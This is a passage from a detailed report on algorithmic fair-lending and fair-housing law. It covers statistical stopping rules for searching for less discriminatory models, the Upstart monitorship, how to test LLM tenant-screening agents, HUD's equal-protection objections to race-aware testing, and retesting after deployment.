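On the German credit data, a much smaller dataset whose gap was already tiny, no search produced a significant improvement. The chosen model had the smallest gap on the test records in only 0.4% to 1.8% of the draws, compared with 1% for picking one of the 100 models at random. With so few records, the evaluation gaps were almost entirely noise.

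Even in the successful searches, the developer often rejected a model that turned out to be less discriminatory than the one chosen. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing companies for considering and rejecting such a model. Their warning is relevant to the proposal by Black, Koepke and colleagues that a plaintiff could use a rejected model as evidence. A developer can protect itself by keeping the evaluation results, which would show whether the rejected model looked better at the time or only in hindsight.

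### When another model is not worth the cost

In *Statistical Guarantees*, as revised in May 2026, Hays, Laufer, Barocas and Raghavan treat the search as a repeated decision about whether the developer should pay to train and test another model, which may have a smaller gap. The developer should stop when the expected improvement is no longer worth the cost.

Suppose another model costs $500, and the developer would pay $1,000 to narrow the gap by one point. It should continue as long as the next model would narrow the gap by more than half a point on average. The difficulty is that the developer doesn't know what the next model will be like. Hays and colleagues solve this by splitting the expected gain into two parts and putting an upper limit on each:

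expected gain = chance that the next model is better × average improvement if it is better

The limit on the chance comes from ranking. Imagine every model that the training procedure could produce, lined up from the smallest gap to the largest. If the best model so far is at the 3rd percentile, the next one has at most a 3% chance of beating it. The developer cannot see the percentile, but after many random draws the best one is unlikely to be far from the front of the line. This is true whatever the gaps themselves look like. After t models, for any t above 1, the chance that the next one is better is at most

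1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

where α is the probability that the limit fails.

The limit on the improvement is simpler. If the best gap so far is 10 points, no model can improve on it by more than 10 points, because the gap can't fall below zero. With α at 5% and a best gap of 10 points, the limits are:

| Models trained | Chance that the next is better, at most | Expected gain from the next, at most |
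|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41% | 4.1 points |
| 101 | 7.3% | 0.73 points |
| 1,001 | 1.0% | 0.10 points |

The developer who needs an expected gain of half a point to keep searching could stop after 158 models if the best gap were still 10 points. If the search had found a model with a gap of 6 points, the developer could stop after 87, because there would be less left to gain.

A developer who promised in advance to train exactly 101 models could claim a smaller upper limit on the chance, about 2.9% instead of 7.3%. The 7.3% limit is higher because it stays valid even if the developer checks the results after every model and stops at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

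The limits are also cautious because they allow for any better model having no gap. If the developer can assume that, among models with small gaps, better ones are never more common than worse ones, the expected gain after 101 models is at most 0.37 points. If the developer knows that no model of this kind can have a gap below 4 points, the limit is 0.44 points. Hays and colleagues tried using the models already trained to estimate the likely improvement, but in their tests this made the limits slightly worse.

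A court could use the same calculation to examine a completed search. A company that stopped after 11 models with a 10-point gap could certify only that a twelfth would gain at most 4.1 points on average, and it would have to explain why it did not pay for one.

### What the stopping rule assumes

The developer must fix the training procedure in advance and draw every model from it independently. The procedure can include random choices of settings or model type. The developer cannot look at the first 50 models and then change how it trains the next 50, although that is how engineers normally work. Hays and colleagues leave this adaptive search for future research.

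Every model in the search must also meet the landlord's needs, so someone has to decide before the search begins how accurate a model must be. The stopping rule does not settle disagreements about that required accuracy.

The model with the smallest measured gap usually has a larger true gap. Hays and colleagues also assume that this understatement does not shrink as the search finds models with smaller measured gaps. If so, measured improvements overstate true improvements on average, and an upper limit on the measured improvement also applies to the true one.

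This assumption failed in some of Hays and colleagues' own tests. The limits should have failed in no more than 5% of searches, but on one dataset they failed in 16% to 38% of searches with plain models and 40% to 48% with Fairlearn models. Hays and colleagues blame the way they simulated the data, and expect the assumption to hold in real searches. They may be right, but a developer with a few thousand records should not promise a court 95% confidence based on the formula alone.

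### Results on Adult, Folktables and HMDA

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on Adult and two other datasets, Folktables and HMDA. They used Folktables, which also comes from the census, to predict who was employed in Alabama in 2018. HMDA contains mortgage applications, and they used those from New York in 2017. They trained each model on part of a sample of 3,000 people and measured the gap between white people and everyone else.

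After about 60 models, training another narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. In several cases, the gains were already tiny after fewer than ten models. The stopping rule could not detect this immediately, so a developer following it would typically train tens of models more than necessary. The rule took longer to stop for logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

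Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million models for an estimated $165, or $0.00004 each, so a developer with models this simple can hardly cite cost as a reason not to train extra ones. Industry models are trained on far more records and cost more to train. More data should also make retrained models more alike, so random retraining would help even less.

### A certificate covers only one training procedure

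The small gains after 60 models do not mean that nothing better exists. The average results on the New York mortgage data show why:

| Training procedure | Average gap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30.0 points | 73.4% |
| Logistic regression with a fairness limit | 24.1 points | 73.3% |
| Random forest | 19.2 points | 74.8% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 19.4 points | 78.0% |

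Gradient-boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A lender that retrained only logistic regression could follow the stopping rule and obtain its certificate, but its models would still have gaps of around 30 points. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard alternative that a plaintiff could find in an afternoon, were more accurate and had a gap about 10 points smaller.

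The fairness limit in the second row set Fairlearn's maximum gap at 20 points, but the finished models averaged 24.1 points, which is another reason to measure the gap on separate records. The limit made little difference on Adult and Folktables, where the plain models had average gaps of 11 points or less.

Hays and colleagues note that retraining is only part of a search. If 100 models are enough under the rule, they suggest that the company turn to other parts of its system. Training a million models would take effort away from that work.

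### The search at Upstart

The fullest public account of a search for an alternative to a working model comes from the monitoring of Upstart, an online lender. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, alleged that lenders who used data on borrowers' education charged graduates of some minority-serving colleges more. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as monitor.

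Upstart had already replaced an input to its model, grouping colleges by graduates' average income instead of by incoming students' average SAT and ACT scores. It also adjusted the incomes so that minority-serving colleges, as it defined them, had the same average as other colleges.

The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes the search for an alternative model. The monitor began searching when a group's approval ratio fell below 0.90 and the difference was statistically significant, which happened only for Black applicants. Optimization software then tried many combinations of Upstart's variables to find ones that reduced the disparity while keeping most of the model's performance. The monitor also tuned the model's hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. It measured performance and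 disparity again for each new model.

The monitor would not recommend an alternative, even if it helped Black applicants, if it performed meaningfully worse, created a new significant disparity for another protected group, or made an existing disparity significantly worse. It would also reject an alternative that predicted risk much less accurately for another group. A developer of a screening agent needs similar conditions, because a change that helps Black applicants could harm families with children or people with disabilities.

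Upstart had already updated its model when the monitor found what was probably a workable alternative, so the monitor could only recommend applying the method to future versions. The developer should run the search as part of each update so that the results apply to the model in use.

The monitor also acknowledged the selective labels problem. Upstart had records only for loans it had approved and applicants had accepted, so the accuracy comparison left out any good borrowers an earlier model had rejected.

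### Two ways to compare accuracy

Upstart adopted almost all of the monitor's recommendations but not its test of whether an alternative was accurate enough. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax's final report, explains that the monitor checked whether the alternative's accuracy fell within the original model's range of uncertainty, while Upstart measured the difference between the two models and the uncertainty in that difference.

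These tests can give opposite results. Suppose a landlord's agent is right about 1,020 of 1,200 past tenancies, or 85%, and an alternative is right about 1,008, or 84%. The agent's 95% confidence interval runs from 83% to 87%, so the alternative passes the monitor's test. But both models were tested on the same tenancies. Suppose they differed on only 30, of which the agent got 21 right and the alternative 9. The interval for the one-point difference then runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. It excludes zero, so the alternative is worse by Upstart's comparison.

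Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether the alternative is less accurate, but a poor way to decide whether the loss matters, because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The monitor made a similar argument in reply, and found that the alternative predicted default alone essentially as well as the original. But Upstart also needed to predict early repayment, and said its business depended on giving lenders and investors the most accurate predictions possible.

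The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that if an alternative had to perform exactly as well as the original, companies might almost never adopt one, and their testing would favor "process over substantive change". In its experience, less discriminatory models often perform somewhat worse on the chosen measure, because the developer built the original to do well on that measure. The monitor has examined models in use, and its experience is less encouraging than the experiments in which models became fairer without performing worse.

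Upstart proposed its own search method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds back corrections during training. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* reports Upstart's claim that the method could substantially reduce approval disparities, which the monitor did not validate. Because of the operational cost, Upstart planned to use the method only when an approval ratio fell below 0.80, and to generally rely on a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor recommended using the new method below 0.90 if it worked.

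### How a plaintiff could show that an alternative exists

A plaintiff who has to prove that an alternative exists has far less to work with than Upstart's monitor had. Training a comparable model takes computing power and data, and the vendor may withhold its model or its records as trade secrets. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose that the plaintiff show a better model exists without building it. Their main example is employment law.

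The idea depends on a Pareto frontier, a curve that gives the smallest prediction error a model can achieve for each size of selection-rate gap. If the company's model lies well above the curve, another model could be at least as accurate with a smaller gap. Finding the curve for a large model would normally mean training many large models, which costs even more than building one alternative.

Cen and colleagues avoid this with a scaling law, a formula for predicting how large models perform from the results of small ones. In simplified form it is

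lowest error = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + f(gap)

where N is the model's size, D is the number of training records, and f is a curve with three more constants. The important feature is that N and D do not appear in f. A larger model or more data moves the whole curve down without changing its shape, so the plaintiff can learn the shape from small models.

The plaintiff would train small models with different values of the fairness weight, fit the formula's seven constants to the results, and then enter the size of the company's model and the number of records used to train it. Suppose the best small model with a 15-point gap has an error of 0.40, the best with a 5-point gap has an error of 0.42, and the formula predicts that every error would be 0.05 lower at the company's scale. A large model with a 5-point gap should then reach an error of 0.37. If the company's model has a 15-point gap and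 an error of 0.38, the plaintiff has evidence that a model with a smaller gap and a lower error is possible.

For this, the plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and the values of N and D, which is much less than plaintiffs have asked for in past cases. Cen and colleagues say as few as seven small models could be enough, since there are seven constants to fit. But fitting seven constants to seven points leaves no data to check the fit. Their own experiments used 100 fairness weights, with three trials of each.

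Those experiments used only invented data, with 20 numbers describing each of 10,000 people. The formula matched the results closely, though several sets of constants fitted about equally well. The underlying theorem assumes that group membership is unrelated to the other facts about a person, and that it lowers everyone's odds of a good outcome by the same factor. The first assumption is false for renters, whose credit histories differ by race. The formula still fitted when the experiments relaxed that assumption, but nobody seems to have tested it on real applicants.

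Cen and colleagues admit that they don't know how courts would receive such evidence. Gillis and colleagues point out that HUD's ban on hypothetical or speculative evidence applies to alternatives too, so a point on a curve with no model behind it could be challenged as speculative. The evidence is probably more useful earlier in the case, when a plaintiff who can show that better models are likely to exist has a stronger argument for making the company hand over its model and data.

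The method is hard to apply to a screening agent. The agent's underlying language model may have learned from most of the public internet, and the vendor may never have trained it on any tenancy records, so it's unclear how many records to enter in the formula. But a plaintiff with access to the agent may not need to train anything, because rewording an instruction or blocking a record search can produce an alternative in minutes.

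### Searching over an agent's instructions and records

No one seems to have published a search over the settings of a tenant-screening agent, so how to run one has to be inferred. The closest evidence is from hiring. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that disparities in selection rates depended on the model, the job, and whether the model could decline to choose between equally qualified candidates. For software engineering jobs, models that had this option selected white candidates more often than Black ones, while models that had to choose did not. A small change in the instructions can therefore have a large effect on disparities, so instructions are worth including in the search.

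A vendor that rents its language model has no direct equivalent of random retraining. A random seed in a random forest produces a particular model, which the landlord can then keep, but an agent's randomness starts afresh with every applicant. Running the agent 100 times and reporting the run with the smallest gap would be a mistake, because all 100 runs come from the same policy and differ only by chance.

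A developer can instead search each part of the agent in the way that suits it:

| Part of the agent | How to search | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Apply every cutoff to the same saved ratings | The best cutoff on the test files |
| Criteria, records and underlying model | Test every combination on a fixed list | The best combination on the list |
| Instructions, drawn at random | Sample from a set of wordings fixed in advance | The limit on further gains, if its assumptions hold |
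| Instructions, rewritten after each result | Read the errors and revise | Only the final version's result on fresh files |

Changing the cutoff score is the easiest first step because the agent does not have to read the files again. Suppose the agent accepts 70% of white applicants and 55% of Black applicants at a cutoff of 70. At a cutoff of 65, it accepts 78% and 68%. Lowering the cutoff therefore narrows the gap from 15 percentage points to 10. The developer still has to show that the landlord can afford to accept the additional tenants, and may have no payment records for people with scores below 70.

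Other choices have only a few options. Three income rules, two ways of treating eviction filings, two kinds of payment history and four language models make 48 combinations. The developer can test them all, so it doesn't need a stopping rule. Testing whole combinations also reveals interactions, for example if removing eviction filings helps only when the agent can see recent rent payments. The developer then needs to test the best combination on files that weren't used in the search.

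Instructions are different because they can be worded in endless ways. Hays and colleagues suggest that their rule could apply to a developer who picks the best of many randomly sampled prompts. The developer could write several hundred versions of an instruction, draw from them at random, discard those that make the agent too inaccurate, and calculate the limit after each draw. The certificate would cover only that set of wordings. If every version told the agent to consider old eviction filings, the developer could draw a thousand and learn nothing about what would happen without the filings.

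Most developers will read the agent's mistakes and rewrite the instruction instead of searching this way, because that produces a good instruction faster. They can then write variations on the rewritten instruction and sample from those. The statistical limit would apply only to this second stage.

Testing an agent also costs much more than retraining a small model. If processing a file costs 10 cents, running one version on 1,200 files costs $120. Testing all 48 combinations would cost $5,760, and testing 1,001 wordings would cost about $120,000.

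Measurement error limits the search for an alternative more than money does. Suppose two versions of an agent disagree on 10% of the files from 800 white and 400 Black applicants. The margin of error for the difference between the two versions' gaps is then nearly 4 percentage points. If the developer can't tell whether the last change in wording narrowed the gap by three points, it is pointless to certify that the next could narrow it by at most a tenth of a point. With ten times as many applicants, the margin would be about 1.2 points. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore test fewer versions on more applicants, starting with changes that could plausibly move the gap by several points, such as changing which records the agent may use.

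The developer gets the strongest guarantees if the agent only extracts facts and a formula makes the decision. The developer can then retrain the formula thousands of times for a few cents, add a fairness term, or use the exact method to show that no other set of weights does better on the landlord's past files.

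## Whether testing by race is itself discrimination

To compare selection rates, a developer has to know or estimate the race of the applicants in the test. In August 2026, HUD argued that disparate-impact liability leads organizations to count people by race in this way and then to discriminate by race. This objection is strong when the agent itself considers an applicant's race, but weak when a developer only measures what the agent does.

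### HUD's argument

HUD made the argument in its proposal to remove disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. It has three premises:

1. An organization can be liable for unequal outcomes that it did not intend and may not know about, so it has to analyze its results by race.
2. If it finds a disparity, the threat of liability pushes it to use race to change the results.
3. Changing results by race means treating racial groups differently, "the exact conduct the Equal Protection Clause forbids".

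The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause restricts how governments may classify people by race. Courts apply strict scrutiny to these classifications, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored way of serving it. HUD concluded that Title VI covers only intentional discrimination, relying on the principle that courts should avoid reading a statute in a way that raises serious constitutional doubts. It did not declare disparate-impact liability itself unconstitutional.

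### Students for Fair Admissions and Ricci

HUD's main authority for the third premise is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that considered applicants' race. The Court found the universities' goals too vague to measure and their racial categories imprecise. It also reasoned that when places are limited, favoring some applicants because of race disadvantages others. This reasoning applies naturally to an agent that considers race when it decides on an application, but the case did not involve a choice between two formulas that both ignored race.

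*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which HUD did not cite, is closer to a developer's situation. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 54% of the white pass rate. The ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion were all white. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results.

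The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well. An employer may take such a step only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and unequal pass rates alone did not meet that standard. The Court decided the case under the employment statute and left the constitutional question open. Justice Scalia warned in a concurrence that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection.

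### From federal funding to private landlords

HUD was writing about organizations that receive federal money. The Department of Justice (2025) explained, in the December 2025 rule whose reasoning HUD adopted, that Title VI prohibits funding recipients from using the same racial classifications that the Equal Protection Clause prohibits governments from using. The argument therefore applies directly to a public housing authority, which is both a government body and a funding recipient.

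The Equal Protection Clause does not bind private landlords, but the Fair Housing Act does, and it protects white applicants too. In *United States v. Starrett City Associates* (1988), the Second Circuit ruled against a private landlord in Brooklyn who limited the number of Black tenants to keep a complex integrated. A private landlord who changes individual decisions by race can therefore violate the Act.

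HUD's argument about how to read the statute carries over less well. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court responded to the same worry by limiting disparate-impact claims rather than rejecting them, and lower courts must follow that decision. The Court could revisit it, and three of the five justices in the majority have since left.

### Measuring selection rates by race

HUD's first premise is largely right, since a company that could be liable for a disparity has good reason to look for one. But measuring a disparity does not change the outcome of anyone's application, so the second and third premises do not apply to measurement alone.

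The Justice Department's rule supports this view. The department kept a provision that funding recipients should have data on the race of the people who benefit from their programs, and noted that such data can help prove intentional discrimination. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* reports that in July 2025, Attorney General Bondi recommended that funding recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

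The law professor Deborah Hellman distinguishes collecting racial information from using it to make decisions. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim discusses Hellman's view along with *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a Texas case about the census. The judge held that asking people their race did not trigger strict scrutiny, because gathering demographic data is different from classifying people to treat them differently.

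HUD also objects that racial categories are arbitrary. That is a fair criticism of a test's quality, since a single "Asian" category could hide a low selection rate for one nationality behind a high rate for another. But it doesn't show that counting people by race is discrimination. A developer should still store racial data where neither the agent nor the leasing staff can see it, so that nobody can plausibly claim it influenced a decision.

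### Choosing between two models that ignore race

The second premise is more plausible once a developer acts on the measurements. In the earlier example of two equally accurate models, model A accepts 82 of 100 white applicants and 58 of 100 Black applicants, while model B accepts 72 and 68. Neither model uses race, but if the developer chooses B because of its smaller gap, ten fewer white applicants get apartments.

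Disparate-impact law does not require a landlord to equalize these numbers, since the landlord can justify the model instead. In its comments on HUD's January proposal, the Legal Defense Fund (2026), a civil rights organization, noted that removing an unnecessary barrier helps everyone it excluded. In the earlier eviction-filing example, dropping the rule would admit ten white applicants as well as 25 Black ones. That change is easier to defend than replacing A with B, although when apartments are scarce, anyone newly admitted may displace someone else.

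HUD's worry is still reasonable, because a company may find it cheaper to equalize its numbers than to defend them in court. Whether choosing B amounts to unequal treatment depends partly on how courts read *Ricci*. Kim argues that New Haven went wrong by undoing results that particular people had relied on, some after spending considerable time and money. The Court said that before using a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), the Second Circuit rejected a white candidate's challenge to a new promotion exam, even assuming the city had adopted it partly to get more racially balanced results. Rental applicants have a weaker claim than New Haven's firefighters because they don't spend months preparing for a particular screening agent.

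*Inclusive Communities* also helps the developer. The Court told judges to design remedies that remove disparities by "race-neutral means", and said that "mere awareness of race" does not doom a housing authority's efforts at the outset. Replacing one race-blind model with another is race-neutral in that sense. However, the Court was discussing court orders and public authorities, not private landlords choosing software.

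A white applicant whom B rejects and A would have accepted could reply that they lost the apartment because of race. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, proposes a similar test of causation for fairness constraints, which is to see whose result changes when the constraint is removed. Kim answers that there is no correct model to compare against. Retraining the same model on another random sample would also change some people's results, so no applicant is entitled to the version that favors them. Her answer is convincing if the developer considered hundreds of versions, but less so if there were only two, because the applicant can then say that a developer who ignored race would have chosen between them by coin toss, giving the applicant a 50% chance of being accepted.

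Opponents can also argue that the same rule must apply whichever race benefits. A landlord who chose A *because* it admits more white people would be discriminating intentionally, even though A ignores race. Under *Students for Fair Admissions*, equal protection means the same thing for every race, so choosing B for its racial effect may seem unlawful too. The developer's best reply is that B spreads errors more evenly. Model A rejects 20% of the Black applicants who would pay reliably and 7.5% of the white ones, while B rejects 11% and 15%. A developer who chooses B for that reason has a better defense than one who wants the totals to match.

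Kim wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions*, so her reading of the law may now be too optimistic. But after that decision, in *Boston Parent Coalition v. School Committee* (2023), the First Circuit upheld a plan that filled places at Boston's selective public schools using grades and ZIP codes, even though officials had wanted a more diverse intake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, with two justices dissenting. That is encouraging for developers, but it does not mean the Court endorsed the ruling.

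### Training with a fairness term that uses race

A fairness term uses race only during training, so the finished model does not take an applicant's race as an input. Some scholars think this makes the method lawful. Kim considers the method's legal status uncertain because a model can learn to use other facts as substitutes for race.

Suppose 90% of applicants from one neighborhood are Black, and living there has no connection with paying rent. Ordinary training gives the neighborhood no weight. With a strong fairness term, the model may add five points for it because that narrows the racial gap. An applicant from the neighborhood who would otherwise be three points below the cutoff then passes, while an applicant from elsewhere with an otherwise identical file fails. The model is in effect giving points for race, though not very accurately, since the neighborhood's white applicants also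 get them and Black applicants from elsewhere don't.

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warned that courts would probably regard fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", which carries serious risks under the Equal Protection Clause. Bent also treats a race-aware constraint as disparate treatment, at least under employment law. According to Kim, Bent considers *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) the most promising defense. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed an employer to reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers, who held 1.83% of the plant's skilled craft jobs but made up 39% of the local workforce. *Weber* offers weak support for a landlord, because it concerns employment and a temporary plan to end severe segregation.

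Kim objects that these scholars assume every use of race in development is discrimination and then look for an excuse. She instead asks what the method does. If the developer can explain each change to the model, for example that it stopped using unreliable eviction records, the model is easier to defend. If the software just adjusts the weights until the selection rates match, the adjustment looks more like a quota.

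A developer can reduce this risk by training the model with and without the fairness term and comparing the weights. If the term added five points for a neighborhood, the developer should remove that feature or show that payment records justify the weight. This is possible for a formula with 20 factors, but much harder for a language model retrained on whole applications.

### Giving the deployed agent race as an input

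Using race in an agent's decisions is the clearest case of the unequal treatment that HUD describes. Separate cutoffs for Black and white applicants, or bonus points for one group, would probably be unlawful even if they eliminated a disparity. Congress prohibited employers from adjusting test scores by race. The Fair Housing Act has no such provision, but its general ban on refusing to rent because of race probably prohibits adjusting applicants' scores by race too.

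Kim defends a narrower use of race. If landlords file for eviction against Black tenants sooner than against white tenants, a filing is weaker evidence of serious arrears when the tenant is Black, and a model that includes the applicant's race can give the filing less weight. Kim argues that this could make predictions more accurate without systematically favoring one group. Kim may be right, but a white and a Black applicant with the same file could still get different answers, which is evidence of disparate treatment in a paired audit. After *Students for Fair Admissions*, a landlord would be unwise to rely on Kim's argument. It is safer to use the fact that explains the difference, such as how many weeks of rent the tenant owed when the landlord filed.

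A single sentence of instructions can make race an input to a language model. An instruction to give Black applicants the benefit of the doubt is a racial preference, even if the developer added it to correct a bias. A developer can tell the model to disregard eviction cases that the landlord lost without creating a racial preference.

| Act | Does liability encourage it? | Does it change who is accepted? | Can an applicant's own race affect the decision? | Legal risk of disparate treatment |
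|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring selection rates | Yes | No | No | Low |
| Choosing between race-blind models by their gap | Yes | Yes, through a rule that applies to everyone | No | Fairly low if both serve the landlord equally well |
| Training with a fairness term | Sometimes | Yes | Indirectly, through substitutes for race | Contested |
| Using race as an input | Possibly, though the law does not require it | Yes | Yes | High |

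### Court rulings in 2025 and 2026

No court seems to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether choosing a model for its smaller racial gap is discrimination. The closest Supreme Court decision is *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), which unanimously held that majority-group plaintiffs in employment cases do not need extra evidence to prove discrimination. If judges apply the same principle to housing, a white applicant who challenges a choice of model will face the same standard of proof as anyone else.

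The equal-protection argument has reached court in a challenge to Colorado's AI Act, which imposed duties on companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the law before it took effect, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the department's claim that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes effectively requires companies to "expressly use demographic characteristics" when they build and use models. The claim goes too far, because a company could reduce disparities by measuring them and choosing between versions of a model that are never given anyone's race.

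The judge has not ruled on that claim. An order of April 27, requested by both xAI and Colorado, postponed xAI's motion for an injunction (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*). In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one about transparency, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that this may make some or all of the claims moot. The case was still pending in October (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

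### Test records in a lawsuit

A developer may worry more about who will read the test results than about whether testing is lawful. In a federal lawsuit, each side can generally demand documents that are relevant and proportionate to the case unless a privilege protects them. A test that found a 15-point gap is plainly relevant, and so is a fairer version that the developer rejected, which Black and colleagues would let a plaintiff use as evidence.

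Since 1996, the Fair Housing Act has made a mortgage lender's voluntary self-test privileged if the lender corrects the possible violations it finds. The provision covers only lending, so landlords and their vendors cannot use it.

Vendors can try to withhold their test results under attorney-client privilege, as Workday did successfully. The privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff who obtains the agent and the applications can run the same test again. Engineers' routine comparisons of versions of the agent do not become privileged just because a lawyer receives a copy. A vendor will also usually lose the privilege if it shares its report with landlords, who need the report to choose their settings.

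Not testing is usually riskier than testing. A disparity exists whether or not anyone has measured it, and a plaintiff may be able to calculate it after a year of real decisions. As Judge Bryant held in the CoreLogic case, a company cannot protect itself by failing to keep racial data. Without tests, the company also has no record of why it chose its agent or what else it considered. If a court ever treated that choice as disparate treatment, the company would have trouble showing the strong basis in evidence that *Ricci* requires. A test report on selection rates alone would not be enough, because the company would also need evidence about justification and alternatives.

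Knowing about a disparity does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court distinguished choosing a policy because it harms a group from choosing it in spite of that harm. But a company that finds an equally good, fairer version of its screening agent and ignores it has produced much of the evidence a plaintiff needs at step three. Testing can therefore worsen the legal position of a company that will not act on the results.

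A white applicant who challenges the choice of model can demand the same records. A note that version B is as accurate as version A and makes fewer mistakes about reliable Black applicants would help the developer. A message telling engineers to keep adjusting the agent until it accepts 55% of Black applicants would look like an order to fill a quota. The developer should therefore write down how well a version must perform, and what would justify preferring it, before comparing selection rates.

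## Changes after deployment and laws that require testing

A test report describes one version of an agent, with particular settings, on one set of applications. After release, the vendor may replace the model, landlords will enter their own criteria, and different people will apply. Even a sound test can therefore become out of date. The law does little about this because very few laws require a test at all.

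### One agent, two landlords

Suppose a vendor tests a screening agent on files from 500 white and 500 Black renters. Landlord A tells the agent to count income from any source, including housing vouchers, and to consider only eviction judgments from the last three years. Landlord B tells it to count only wages and to consider every eviction filing from the last seven years. The model, the vendor's instructions and the files are the same for both.

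| Settings | White applicants accepted | Black applicants accepted | Gap | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord A: any income, recent judgments | 425 (85%) | 405 (81%) | 4 points | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| Wages only, recent judgments | 385 (77%) | 315 (63%) | 14 points | 0.82 | 4.8 |
| Landlord B: wages only, all filings | 375 (75%) | 260 (52%) | 23 points | 0.69 | 7.6 |

With landlord A's settings, the agent meets the four-fifths guideline and the gap is not statistically significant. With landlord B's settings, it fails both tests. Changing only the income rule (middle row) adds 10 of the 19 extra points, though the split might differ if the vendor changed the eviction rule first. A vendor who advertised this agent as "tested for bias" would mislead landlord B unless the report also gave the settings.

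### How a test result goes out of date

Many vendors rent their language model from another company, which may update or retire it on its own schedule. No one seems to have published figures on how an update changed a tenant-screening agent's selection-rate gap, or on how the agent's test results compared with its live decisions.

The closest evidence on changes after deployment comes from the hiring and lending studies described earlier. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, most of the later models reversed the oldest model's bias toward white names, so a vendor who upgraded could have seen the direction of the bias change. Karvonen and Marks widened racial gaps just by adding details about the employer, and Black, Gillis and Hall found that a loan model's gap between men and women more than tripled in a more rural area. Vendors and landlords routinely make the same kinds of changes, though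 these studies did not follow one product from release into use.

A new tool can also change the result. Suppose an agent accepts 70% of white applicants and 62% of Black applicants. The vendor then adds a tool that checks documents for forgery, and the agent rejects anyone the tool flags. Among the people the agent would have accepted, the tool flags 2% of the white applicants and 8% of the Black applicants, perhaps because more of the Black applicants use prepaid cards whose statements look unusual. The selection rates fall to 68.6% and 57.0%, and the gap grows from 8 points to 11.6, even though neither the model nor the landlord's criteria changed. Staff overrides can also widen a gap without anyone noticing.

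Landlords can look for such changes in live decisions, but this is slow. Suppose the test found a 4-point gap, and the agent now accepts 80% of white applicants and 66% of Black applicants, a 14-point gap. A landlord would need about 300 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point increase. A landlord with 15 Black applicants a month would need 20 months to reach that number. A vendor whose customers together receive 300 applications a month from Black renters could detect the increase in one month, provided the landlords use similar settings and someone knows or estimates the applicants' race.

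### When to test again

Colorado's new law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines "material update" in a way that developers could use as a starting point. The term means a change to the software, model parameters, default settings or documentation that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is "likely to materially affect" the tool's outputs, performance or stated use. Routine maintenance and bug fixes with no such effect do not count.

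The definition has two weaknesses as a trigger for testing. The developer has to predict the effect of a change before measuring it, although rewording one instruction can move a selection-rate gap. It also covers only what the developer does, so a landlord who switches from A's settings to B's has not made a material update. A more complete list would match each kind of change to a test:

| Change | What to repeat |
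|---|---|
| New version of the language model | The whole test, including the paired audit |
| Reworded instructions | Run the saved files through the old and new versions and compare |
| Landlord's criteria outside the tested range | Run the saved files with the new criteria |
| New tool or source of records | The whole test, plus a check of the tool's errors for each group |
| New city, or a shift in who applies | Reweight the saved results, or collect new files if too few resemble the new applicants |
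| More overrides by staff | Compare final decisions with the agent's recommendations |

Reweighting takes little compute because the developer does not have to run the agent again. The developer only needs to know how the new applicants differ from the old ones, for example in how many have short credit histories.

A vendor that rents its model also needs to detect unannounced changes. It can do this by running the same 200 files through the agent every week. If about six decisions normally change between runs but 20 change one week, the agent has almost certainly changed.

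### What the release record should hold

A court may examine an agent years after its release, when the vendor has replaced the model and the engineers have left. Outsiders already struggle to get evidence about algorithms. Chien and colleagues list "information barriers" among five problems in discrimination investigations that they want researchers to work on. A good release record would give both sides something to examine:

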